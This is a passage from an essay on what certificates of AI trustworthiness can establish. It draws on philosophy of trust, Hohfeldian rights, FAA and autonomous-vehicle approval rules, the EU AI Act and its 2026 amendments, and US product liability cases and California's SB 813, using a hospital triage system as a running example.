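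Simion and Kelp also mean their theory to explain the lists of desirable properties that governments and companies publish. An expert group advising the European Commission, for example, named seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and accountability. On their account, a property belongs on the list for a kind of system if such a system needs it to meet its function-based obligations. Credit-scoring software should be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. They think a diagnostic system needn't be especially explainable to patients, since lay people would understand little of the explanation. That conclusion seems hasty for triage, where most patients could follow an explanation such as "your blood pressure is dangerously low."

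A more serious weakness is that a new kind of system has no history to supply the norms that would override a bad design. Its norms can come only from the designer's intentions, so the problem of the badly designed cancer detector arises again for the first product of its type.

Kelp and Simion (2024, in *Trustworthy AI*) answer several objections to their theory. J. Adam Carter raises a dilemma about which functions create relevant obligations. If every function does, YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching, could be maximally trustworthy while it spreads conspiracy theories. If only the function of representing the world accurately does, as in tumour detection, the theory can't classify AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs, as trustworthy at all.

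Kelp and Simion accept that every function counts. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't part of its function. They compare it with a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, even though what he does is abhorrent. Moral norms bear on whether people should use the recommender or modify it, but not on how trustworthy it is.

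Rune Nyrup shares Carter's worry and proposes deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in, because AI systems play human-like roles. Kelp and Simion reply that factory machines have also replaced humans, and it is implausible that moral norms apply to those machines.

Their position is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" less useful to a hospital. Suppose a triage system's function is to keep the queue short, and it does this by rating urgent patients as less urgent than they are. It would be trustworthy at its job even though it endangers patients. On this theory, a certificate that describes a system as "trustworthy" has to specify the task, and the hospital has to ask whether patients need that task done.

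The certificate also has to state which conditions count as normal. Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function doesn't oblige a system to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion agree, and point out that a satellite navigation device never installed in a car has breached no obligation. An artefact ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. For a triage system trained on a city hospital's records, somebody has to decide whether a rural emergency department counts as normal conditions.

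### People around the machine

In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song defends the goodwill theory. On the usual view, trust can be betrayed while mere reliance can only be disappointed, and it seems odd to accuse software of betrayal. Song therefore requires the technology to be reliable and the people involved with it to be trustworthy.

Kelp and Simion are less sure that software can't betray us. They borrow Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow and be disappointed if he doesn't, but you have no right to feel betrayed, because he has no obligation to feed you. If trust, unlike reliance, involves expecting someone to do what they should, then we can trust software, because there are facts about how it should work. They also note that people say they distrust a neighbour's old car because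 it hasn't passed a safety test in years. Anyone who thinks trust in machines is impossible has to explain why so many people talk this way.

A better objection to Song's network is that each part could meet Song's conditions while some people still had good reason not to trust the whole. A hospital might have reliable software and kind nurses, for example, but still leave patients who speak little English waiting longest because nobody arranged for an interpreter when the software collects their symptoms.

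Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, argues that we shouldn't apply trust to AI. Drawing on work by Jones and Thomas Simpson, he holds that the purpose of trust is to help people overcome their vulnerability. For that, it matters that the trusted party can respond to being trusted. For example, a colleague who knows you are counting on her has an extra reason to turn up. Al thinks animals and institutions could respond in this way, but narrow AI systems cannot. He concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and whom we can hold responsible.

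This matters in a hospital, where a patient whom the software wrongly sends to the back of the queue can't get an apology or compensation from it. If everyone speaks of trusting the software, the developer may find it easier to avoid giving either. But Viehoff points out a problem that this debate tends to neglect. If machines are not the kind of thing anyone can trust, then no one can distrust them either. A nurse who says "I don't trust this system" would then be making a conceptual mistake, even though she may be giving a useful warning.

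Philip Nickel's theory, as Viehoff describes it, avoids this problem. On this theory, trusting a diagnostic system means giving it discretion over something valuable and expecting the system itself to serve its purpose. If it fails, the blame goes to its designer. For triage, this seems the best of the proposals, because the nurse can distrust the software and the patient can still hold someone responsible.

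C. Thi Nguyen offers a different account, on which trusting something means relying on it without stopping to ask whether it will work. We can trust a climbing rope this way, or the ground under our feet. A certificate can encourage this attitude toward an AI system. That saves time when the system is sound, but when an unsound system has passed certification, that trust may stop nurses from checking results that look wrong.

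### Trustworthy or acceptably risky

Governments have their own reasons to want people to trust AI. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the first article of the EU's AI Act refers to promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, although the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk.

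Their evidence is the wording of the proposal, which required high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before reaching the market, in order to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness", and required any remaining risks to be "acceptable". For legal purposes, a system thus became trustworthy when someone, often the developer who wants to sell it, judged its risks acceptable.

In the triage example, a system exactly at the agreed limit would make about ten dangerous errors a year at the hospital. Testing can show whether a system is likely to stay within the limit, but not whether ten errors is acceptable. That depends on how many errors the nurses would make without the software and on which patients suffer from them. Experts know more than patients about error rates, but it isn't obvious that they should have more say in how many errors are acceptable.

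An AI system can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy, and the reverse is also possible. A poor triage system may pose little risk if a doctor checks every one of its decisions, though nobody would call it trustworthy. A system that scores citizens on their social behaviour might be very accurate, and therefore trustworthy at its task in Kelp and Simion's sense, while the law prohibits it because the practice itself is unacceptable.

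Laux and colleagues also object to labelling a system trustworthy before it goes on sale. They think developers and institutions establish trustworthiness over time, through repeated controls, communication and accountability. They are right to object to the label, but their account of trustworthiness is slightly misleading, because a triage system already has some disposition to err on the day it is tested. The software and the patients both change, however, so the evidence goes out of date and a single assessment can't support the label for long.

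They also warn against confusing trustworthiness with people's actual trust. In the 71 papers they reviewed on AI in the public sector, they found ample support for the idea that people trust AI more when a human is involved in the decision. A developer could exploit this by adding a human supervisor who changes almost nothing, which would raise trust without making patients any safer. None of the empirical studies in the review had participants from the EU, so they doubt that anyone knows how the law will affect trust there.

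*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more favourable to the Act as adopted. It interprets the law as using risk to devise "proxies of trustworthiness", with the CE marking as a rule of thumb whose accuracy public authorities oversee. This is a fair answer to the charge of conflation, because people can use a proxy without mistaking it for the real thing. Doctors, for example, treat a high temperature as a sign of infection without thinking the two are the same. But this answer leaves open who should decide which risks are acceptable, and a proxy is useful only if someone checks how well it tracks what it stands for.

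### The claims a certificate could support

What a certifier would need to examine depends on which of these accounts is correct.

| Account | What the certifier would examine | Claim the certificate could support |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, Jones) | The motives of the people responsible | The developer has acted as a well-meaning developer would |
| Commitment (Hawley), applied to the developer | The developer's promises and its record of keeping them | The developer has so far done what it undertook to do |
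| Function (Simion and Kelp) | What the system is for, and how well it does it in normal conditions | The system is strongly disposed to do the named task in the named conditions |
| Network (*Network of AI and trustworthy*) | The software and the people who build, run and supervise it | The software is reliable and those people have behaved responsibly |
| Reliability without trust (Al) | The system's error rate on representative cases | The system is reliable enough to use, and trust belongs with people |
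| Acceptable risk (the AI Act proposal, as Laux and colleagues read it) | The remaining risks and the measures that limit them | The assessor judged the remaining risks acceptable |

The test on 1,000 past cases is directly relevant to the claims about function and reliability. Both are versions of the claim that matters most to the hospital, that relying on the system for triage is justified. The hospital can accept that claim without deciding whether its reliance amounts to trust. A certificate for the developer's management, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is more relevant to the claims about commitments and networks because it covers how the company finds risks and corrects mistakes.

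Goodwill is much harder to certify. An auditor can read a developer's policies and complaint records, but a company that only wants the certificate could produce the same documents as one that cares about patients.

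## When passing gives a legal right to deploy

A developer whose triage system has passed its test may claim "the right to deploy" it. This could mean that selling the system is no longer illegal, that the regulator must now issue a permit, or that nobody can add restrictions later. A scheme can grant one of these legal advantages without the others.

### Liberties, claims and immunities

The American law professor Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld separated these meanings in a 1913 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He thought lawyers and judges reasoned badly because they used the word "right" for several kinds of legal relation. To fix this, he described each relation by what it means for a second person.

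You have a liberty to do something if you have no duty to refrain from it. (Hohfeld called this a "privilege", but "liberty" is now more common.) Two people who see a coin on the pavement each have a liberty to pick it up. Neither has to stand aside for the other, so the slower one may gain little from the liberty.

A claim puts a duty on somebody else. If you have paid for a seat at a concert, the hall has a duty to let you sit in it. An immunity protects you against changes to your legal position. A tenant whose lease fixes the rent for a year has an immunity against an increase, because the landlord can't lawfully impose one until the year is over. Hohfeld called the ability to make such changes a power. A regulator uses a power when it issues a permit, because the permit ends the developer's duty not to sell.

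For the triage system, these advantages matter at different times. A claim matters after the system passes but before the regulator issues the permit. If the regulator refuses the permit, a developer with a claim can ask a court to order the regulator to issue it, while a developer without one can usually ask only that the regulator decide lawfully, which may lead to a second refusal. The permit gives the developer a liberty to sell the system. An immunity would matter if, a year later, the regulator wanted to require a nurse to confirm every ranking.

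In Feinberg's terms, passing gives the applicant a claim to the permit only if it is a qualification condition. If it is only an eligibility condition, the regulator may still refuse the permit.

### A claim to an aircraft certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new aircraft model by issuing a type certificate before a company can build the model for sale. Any interested person may apply for a certificate under part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR). Under 14 CFR 21.21, the applicant "is entitled to a type certificate" for an ordinary aircraft once the FAA has made certain findings.

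The applicant first submits the design, test reports and calculations. The FAA must then find that the aircraft meets the applicable noise, emissions and airworthiness requirements. An aircraft may fall short of an airworthiness requirement if something else about it provides an equivalent level of safety. The FAA must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for the category of aircraft the applicant has chosen.

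The wording is weaker for imported aircraft. Under section 21.29, the FAA "may issue" a type certificate when the exporting country's authority has certified that the design meets the requirements. On the wording alone, an American manufacturer that meets the conditions is entitled to a certificate, while the FAA can refuse one to a foreign manufacturer that meets the conditions for imports.

The finding that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe is unusually open-ended. Suppose a triage system handles all 1,000 past cases without a dangerous error, but the certifier notices that it confuses two patients who have the same surname and arrive within a minute of each other. None of the 1,000 cases included such a pair, so under the original test the certifier would have to issue the certificate. If the test also required a finding that no feature makes the system unsafe, the certifier would have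 to refuse until the developer fixed the fault.

This brings the qualification condition much closer to the desert basis, since the examiner must look for danger itself as well as for failure on a list of tests. The two still differ because the applicant's entitlement depends on what the FAA finds. An aircraft with an unnoticed fault can therefore meet the condition and still be unsafe.

The entitlement still has value even though an official can refuse a design as unsafe. The official has to connect the refusal to some feature or characteristic of the aircraft, and the applicant can dispute the engineering. The official can't base a refusal on a wish to protect a rival manufacturer or a belief that there are already enough aircraft models on the market, as they could under a rule that allowed refusal for any reason.

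The objection has more force for AI. An engineer who thinks a wing is too weak can point to the wing, but an official who fears that a triage model will misjudge patients unlike those in its training data may be unable to identify the faulty part of the model, or even show that there is a fault. The official must then either refuse the certificate on vague grounds or issue it despite the doubt.

Aviation law also allows the FAA to write special conditions, under section 21.16, when an aircraft has a novel or unusual design feature that the existing standards don't adequately cover. The applicant has to meet these too, and they are meant to provide a level of safety equivalent to the ordinary rules. A regulator could do the same for a triage system that interviews patients, since a test on written records would hardly assess its interviewing. The developer would still have a right to a certificate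 if it met all the conditions, but it would no longer know all of them from the start.

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design and doesn't by itself make it lawful to build or fly anything. Section 21.6 generally requires manufacturers of new aircraft to that design to hold or license the type certificate and to meet separate production rules. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness approval, which certifies that it conforms to the design and is in a condition for safe operation. In the triage case, this would be like certifying the software once and then checking each hospital's installation.

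Manufacturers have only limited protection against changes in the rules. An applicant normally has to meet the requirements in force on the date of the application, though the FAA can specify otherwise. An application for an aircraft in the transport category, which includes large airliners, lasts five years, so a company can design an airliner without worrying that every new rule will force it to start again. But the FAA can add duties after certification. In 2001 it ordered the holders of type certificates for many turbine-powered airliners, including designs it had approved as far back as 1958, to review the safety of their fuel tanks and develop changes to correct any design that fell short.

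### Driverless vehicles and official discretion

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives developers a weaker claim to approval than American aviation law does. Under section 3, the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, "may authorise" a vehicle for use as an automated vehicle. The minister must think it satisfies the "self-driving test", which roughly means that it can drive itself safely and legally in at least some circumstances. The vehicle must also meet any initial requirements the minister has set in regulations.

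The minister can't authorise a vehicle that fails either condition, but nothing in this wording obliges the minister to authorise one that meets both. In Feinberg's terms, satisfying the self-driving test is an eligibility condition. A manufacturer whose vehicle satisfies it has a claim to a lawful decision, but not to a favourable one. British courts can overturn a decision that is irrational or that uses a power for a purpose Parliament did not intend.

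According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the minister also can't authorise any vehicle, however good, until a statement of safety principles has taken effect. This is because the principles are meant to guide authorisation decisions and improve road safety. The notes explain that an authorisation may cover a single vehicle, several identified vehicles or a whole type.

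An authorised vehicle must continue to meet requirements. The Act allows the minister to make regulations with "ongoing authorisation requirements", which may oblige the holder to comply with conditions the minister sets. The manufacturer's entitlement to deploy is therefore conditional from the start and lasts only while it meets these requirements.

California also prohibits manufacturers from deploying autonomous vehicles on public roads until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has approved their applications. Companies that are only testing their vehicles follow other provisions.

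The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to PYMNTS, a trade news site, a manufacturer must submit a "safety case", a detailed account of how its driving system deals with a wide range of safety concerns, and must meet testing and mileage thresholds before commercial deployment. PYMNTS describes the department as having substantial authority to evaluate these documents and to approve or deny permits. Even if an adequate safety case entitled a manufacturer to a permit, the department would still decide what counts as adequate. That judgment leaves more room for disagreement than a mileage count does, since two competent examiners could easily differ on whether a company has adequately addressed driving in fog.

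The Californian rules also show that a permit may give its holder little immunity. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the department can now restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather in which its vehicles operate, when public safety requires it. A company might keep its permit but have to take its cars off the road whenever it rains. This weakens the manufacturer's position, but it also gives the department options between leaving a permit untouched and revoking it. A regulator without such options may hesitate to act on a moderate worry. An equivalent power over the triage system would let a regulator stop its use for small children while hospitals continued to use it for adults.

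When a technology is new, there is a good argument for letting officials refuse a vehicle that has passed its tests. Nobody yet knows which tests predict safety on the road, so a minister who must authorise every vehicle that passes will sometimes have to authorise one that experts have good reason to fear. The argument against this discretion is Rawls's point about legitimate expectations. A company that has met the published requirements can legitimately expect authorisation, but a minister made nervous by a recent crash involving an unrelated car could refuse it.

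Discretion also makes a permit weaker evidence that a system is trustworthy. A hospital can look up a fixed test that a system has passed, but if a minister decided to authorise the system, the hospital can't be sure whether the decision rested on safety evidence, industrial policy or both. The American aviation rule seems a better compromise, because it leaves room for unforeseen dangers but requires the official to find one before refusing a permit. However, it suits a field with long experience of what makes its products dangerous, and AI regulators may need more discretion until they have comparable experience.

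### The European route to market

For many high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act, the developer checks its own product, declares that it complies and puts it on sale without a permit from a public authority.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cooley, it came into force on 27 July 2026. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, has published an unofficial mark-up of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

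A developer, whom the Act calls the provider, first works out whether its system is high-risk. A system can fall into this category if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product has to undergo an outside assessment. It can also do so if it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. A provider can conclude that a system for a listed use poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that puts ambulance notes into a standard format might qualify for this exception. The provider has to document its conclusion and register the system, and it can't use the exception if the system profiles people.

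A high-risk system has to meet requirements on matters such as risk management and data. Before sale, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance and appropriate to its purpose. The Act doesn't supply the thresholds, so a limit of one dangerous error in 10,000 patients would have to come from somewhere else, such as a technical standard or the provider's own judgement. The data must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The Act presumes that the system meets this requirement if the provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting. The presumption would not cover a triage system trained only on a city hospital's records and used in a remote rural hospital.

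Standards can give a provider a broader presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is written by a European standards organisation at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption on its own. If the standards organisations fail to produce the standard it requested, the Commission can in some circumstances write "common specifications", which create the same presumption.

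Providers may comply in another way, but following the standard is legally safer because anyone trying to show that the system breaks the law must then overcome the presumption that it complies. The presumption is a rule about what officials should assume, and it adds nothing to what anyone knows about the product. It is equally strong whatever the standard requires, but conformity is good evidence of safety if the standard sets a demanding limit on errors and much weaker evidence if it mainly requires written procedures.

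The system then undergoes a conformity assessment. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including triage, the provider checks its own system against the requirements without an outside body, a procedure called internal control. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may use internal control only if they have fully applied the harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product.

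| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Main obligations apply from | Longest period for a notified body's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric system in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 | Four years |
| Other use in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 | No certificate needed |
| Regulated product, such as a medical device, or its safety component | Whoever the law for that product specifies | 2 August 2028 | Five years |

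Some systems belong in more than one row. Software that sorts emergency patients may well be a medical device, and EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. If the software is a medical device, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the medical device procedure. So whether an outsider examines the triage system before sale may depend on whether it counts as a medical device. For patients, this is a little arbitrary, since a dangerous error does the same harm in either case.

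After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the requirements. The provider thereby assumes responsibility for compliance and must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. It also attaches the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. For most Annex III uses, it must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market.

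The CE marking can therefore provide quite different evidence depending on who assessed the system. If the system went through internal control, the marking records only the developer's own declaration. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A hospital buyer should look for this number and, if it is missing, may want to ask for the test results.

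A provider that has followed all these steps is free to sell its system. Under internal control, it has no permit to claim, because no outside body has to approve the system and so none can unreasonably refuse. Where the law requires a notified body, the provider depends on that body's decision, and the Act requires that an appeal procedure be available.

The Act also contains one discretionary permission. A national authority "may authorise" particular high-risk systems temporarily in its own territory before the provider has finished the conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, and other member states then have 15 days to object. For AI in regulated products, only the exceptions in those products' own laws apply.

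Some systems will be free to stay on the market without any assessment under the Act. The Omnibus protects high-risk systems that a provider lawfully sold before the new obligations apply, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, selling one unit is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. Two companies might write identical software for ranking job applicants and sell it to private employers, one making its first sale on 1 December 2027 and the other two days later. The first could keep selling copies without assessing them, while the second would have to go through the whole procedure, even though their products are equally trustworthy. Systems intended for public authorities don't get this indefinite protection, and their providers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

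Postponing a law's start date always creates such a boundary, and making companies recall thousands of working systems on a single day would have caused its own problems. But a buyer in 2029 shouldn't assume that every high-risk system lawfully on sale has been through a conformity assessment.

### How far the permission reaches

One purpose of the AI Act is to let a company sell the same product across the Union. According to its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. A provider that has complied with the Act in Spain shouldn't normally need a French certificate as well before selling in France. In Hohfeld's terms, the provider has an immunity, because France lacks the power to take away its liberty to sell by adding requirements of its own.

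The immunity has exceptions. Member states may keep or introduce laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and may pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to identify people in a crowd by their faces. Other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety still apply. National authorities can also act against individual products, including, under Article 82, systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

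The immunity doesn't hold against the Union itself either. Besides postponing obligations, the Omnibus banned certain systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, a company may not put an image generator on the market if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The exemption for older systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, so a company can't keep selling a system that violates the ban just because it was legal when sales began.

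A notified body's certificate is valid for the period stated on it, up to the maximum in the table, and the body can extend it after a reassessment. A self-assessed system has no certificate to expire. Both kinds of system need a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

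If a system continues to learn after its sale, changes that the provider planned for and described in the technical documents don't count as a substantial modification. This is sensible, since nobody could reassess a system every time it learned from another patient. But the software in use in the third year may behave differently from the software anyone tested.

### Finding a buyer

Like the restaurant in Nozick's example, a developer with a liberty to sell has no claim to customers. The hospital can turn down the triage system because it dislikes the price or doubts that the software will work with its patient records, without having to prove that the system is unsafe.

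The hospital may also have duties of its own. Under the AI Act, a public authority must register its use of most kinds of listed high-risk system before starting, and some users must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. A developer's CE marking doesn't fulfil these duties. So even a hospital that wants to buy the system may need several months before it can use it.

Buyers can require certificates that no law requires. A hospital could, for instance, refuse to consider any supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A developer without one could then look for other customers. But if every hospital in the country had the same rule, the developer would still be legally free to sell but would have no buyers, which would hurt its finances about as much as a legal ban.

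A buyer's demand for a certificate still differs from a legal requirement. A hospital can drop its own demand when it finds an uncertified product it likes, but it can't waive an act of parliament. A private buyer usually doesn't have to explain a refusal to the developer and offers no appeal. Getting the certificate doesn't entitle the developer to the contract either, unless the buyer has promised it. Public buyers have less freedom. Under EU procurement law, for example, a public body that asks for a particular label generally has to accept others that confirm equivalent requirements.

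Private demands of this kind can make patients safer, though it isn't obvious that they do. A buyer knows things that a legislator doesn't. A rural hospital can ask how the triage system performs on elderly patients who arrive late, and it can refuse to buy the system if the developer has never checked. But a purchasing department may also ask for whatever certificate neighbouring hospitals ask for, even one that covers only the developer's management, and the cost of getting certified may drive away a small developer with a better product.

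A cautious hospital could also use the contract to address its questions. The certificate does not entitle the hospital to monthly error figures from the developer, notice before an update, or a refund if performance drops. A developer that wants the sale badly enough may agree to all of these as contract terms, which the hospital could then enforce.

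## What a certificate counts for in court after harm

A driver who carelessly knocks down a cyclist can't avoid paying damages by producing a driving licence. The licence allowed the person to drive, but it doesn't determine who pays for the injury. Courts could treat a certificate for an AI system the same way, though legislatures sometimes give certificates much more legal force.

Suppose the certified triage system sends a man with a heart attack to the back of the queue, the delay permanently damages his heart, and he sues the developer. For negligence, he has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. Under strict product liability, he has to show that the system was defective, but he can win even if the developer took reasonable care. The certificate could affect his claim in any of five ways, listed below from strongest to weakest.

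| Effect of the certificate | The injured man's position |
|---|---|
| It bars the claim | The court dismisses the case, however good his evidence of carelessness |
| It is a complete defence | He can sue, but he loses once the developer proves that the system held a valid certificate |
| It creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless he produces evidence that it wasn't |
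| It is evidence among other evidence | The court weighs it with test results, complaints and expert opinion |
| It is irrelevant | The court decides the case as if there were no certificate |

Presumptions vary in strength. Texas courts presume that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that caused the injury. The injured person can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld information from the regulator. The first option lets a court judge the standard itself, as well as whether the product met it.

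Pennsylvania is an example of the weakest effect. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), its Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep a jury from hearing that a scaffold met government and industry safety standards. The man who fell through the scaffold had sued under strict liability, so the jury had to decide whether the scaffold was defective. Evidence about standards might have shifted its attention to how responsibly the maker had behaved.

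The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A developer that met every requirement gets no presumption that its product was free of defects, though the court takes the requirements into account.

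### Pacemakers, catheters and drugs

In the United States, the effect of a medical device's approval in court depends largely on what the regulator examined. A 1976 federal statute forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Manufacturers argued that this also blocks lawsuits under state law, because a jury that awards damages for a bad design is in effect requiring a different one. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it pre-emption.

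The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) and allowed Lora Lohr to sue over a pacemaker that failed in 1990, after which she needed emergency surgery. The device had reached the market through a shorter route known as 510(k), which only required the manufacturer to show that it was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent an average of about 20 hours on each such review. It had compared the pacemaker with an older product without deciding whether either was safe, so it had set no particular design requirement for a jury to contradict.

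During an operation in 1996, Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA looks for reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and spends about 1,200 hours on an average application. After approval, the manufacturer generally can't make design changes that affect safety without the FDA's permission. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the approval imposed federal requirements, so federal law barred Riegel's claims that the design and label should have been different.

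Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, argued that juries are badly placed to judge a design because they see the patient it injured and not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients from dangerous devices and was unlikely to have taken away their right to compensation without saying so. Scalia's point has some force for triage software, since patients whose heart attacks are caught by the system don't sue. But it assumes that the regulator weighed the benefits and risks correctly, and when a device that shouldn't have passed injures someone, that person bears the cost of the regulator's mistake.

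Even after premarket approval, a patient can still sue under a state rule that matches the federal requirements, for example because the manufacturer did not build the device to the approved design. Most AI-enabled devices on the American market were cleared through 510(k), so a patient injured by one will usually be in Lohr's position.

A thorough examination is not enough to bar claims, as *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows. A Vermont clinic injected Diana Levine with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, which warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method the clinic used. Wyeth argued that it couldn't be liable for using an approved label. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Congress had enacted a pre-emption clause for devices but not for prescription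 drugs, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for approval. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because they must copy the original drug's label.

So a manufacturer's freedom to act on new information affects how much its approval counts in court. The developer of the triage system can probably correct a fault with an update, so by Levine's reasoning it should be liable if it learns of the fault and does nothing. If a regulator had to approve every update first, the developer would have a stronger defense.

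### How California's shield became a piece of evidence

Over 18 months, California's legislature moved one AI bill, SB 813, down this scale. The idea for the bill came partly from the policy researcher Dean Ball, who proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private bodies under government oversight should certify developers who opt in. In exchange, the developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful injury) when customers misused their models. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, and Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it.

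The text of 26 March 2025 offered more protection than Ball had proposed. It gave a complete defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence applied if a private body designated by the state's Attorney General had certified the model or application and the certificate was in force when the injury occurred. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

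Legislative staff were hostile in their analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) hearing. They called the effect "near total immunity" and pointed out that it would protect companies that used a certified system as well as the developer. In their example, a company buys a certified driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could recover damages from neither that company nor the developer. Buyers would also have a reason not to investigate, since a company unaware of any problems could hardly have caused harm intentionally.

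The staff also predicted that competing certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients, and that developers would do little more than the certificate required. A coalition of consumer and children's groups noted that the shield would apply even while a certifier was withdrawing the certificate. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that a shield was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had met a good standard. If the standard was poor, they argued, people the company had harmed shouldn't lose their claims.

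In a discussion on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, a defender of the proposal argued that lawsuits may do little to prevent catastrophes, because a company already facing losses many times what would bankrupt it has little reason to care if they grow. For smaller harms, the defender expected courts to make decisions that damaged AI development for little gain. The defender also noted that the state could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, which would end protection for all its clients at once. But even this defender was open to weaker protection, such as a presumption of care for the largest harms, or liability after the fact when a harm was bad enough for the developer to lose its certificate. Critics in the same discussion thought liability was most valuable against dangers that nobody had foreseen, since a certifier can't test for those. The critics' argument seems stronger,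 because most injuries from triage software would be far too small to bankrupt a company, so the threat of lawsuits could still deter it.

McNerney accepted a rebuttable presumption in place of the complete defence. Under the version described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care until someone introduced admissible evidence that the court found contradicted this. Companies that only used the system lost their protection.

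This may have been a much weaker benefit than it sounds. Even without the presumption, the injured man in an ordinary negligence case has to prove that the developer was careless. The Texas presumption is harder to overcome, because he must discredit the standard or show that the manufacturer withheld information. A presumption like California's would mainly have helped developers get weak cases dismissed early.

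The Appropriations Committee's staff warned that the presumption could lead to more lawsuits and make them more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 for each eight-hour day in court. The committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy. That October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman expected a revised bill with a different type of legal protection. By January 2026, the presumption was no longer among the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade association that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it lacked "clear incentives".

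Amendments in July replaced the presumption with new wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes the new wording only to "further stakeholder feedback". Objections about victims and incentives are the documented reason for the earlier change from a defence to a presumption. The same objections probably led to the presumption's removal, but neither committee explained it. The new wording allows roughly what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do anyway.

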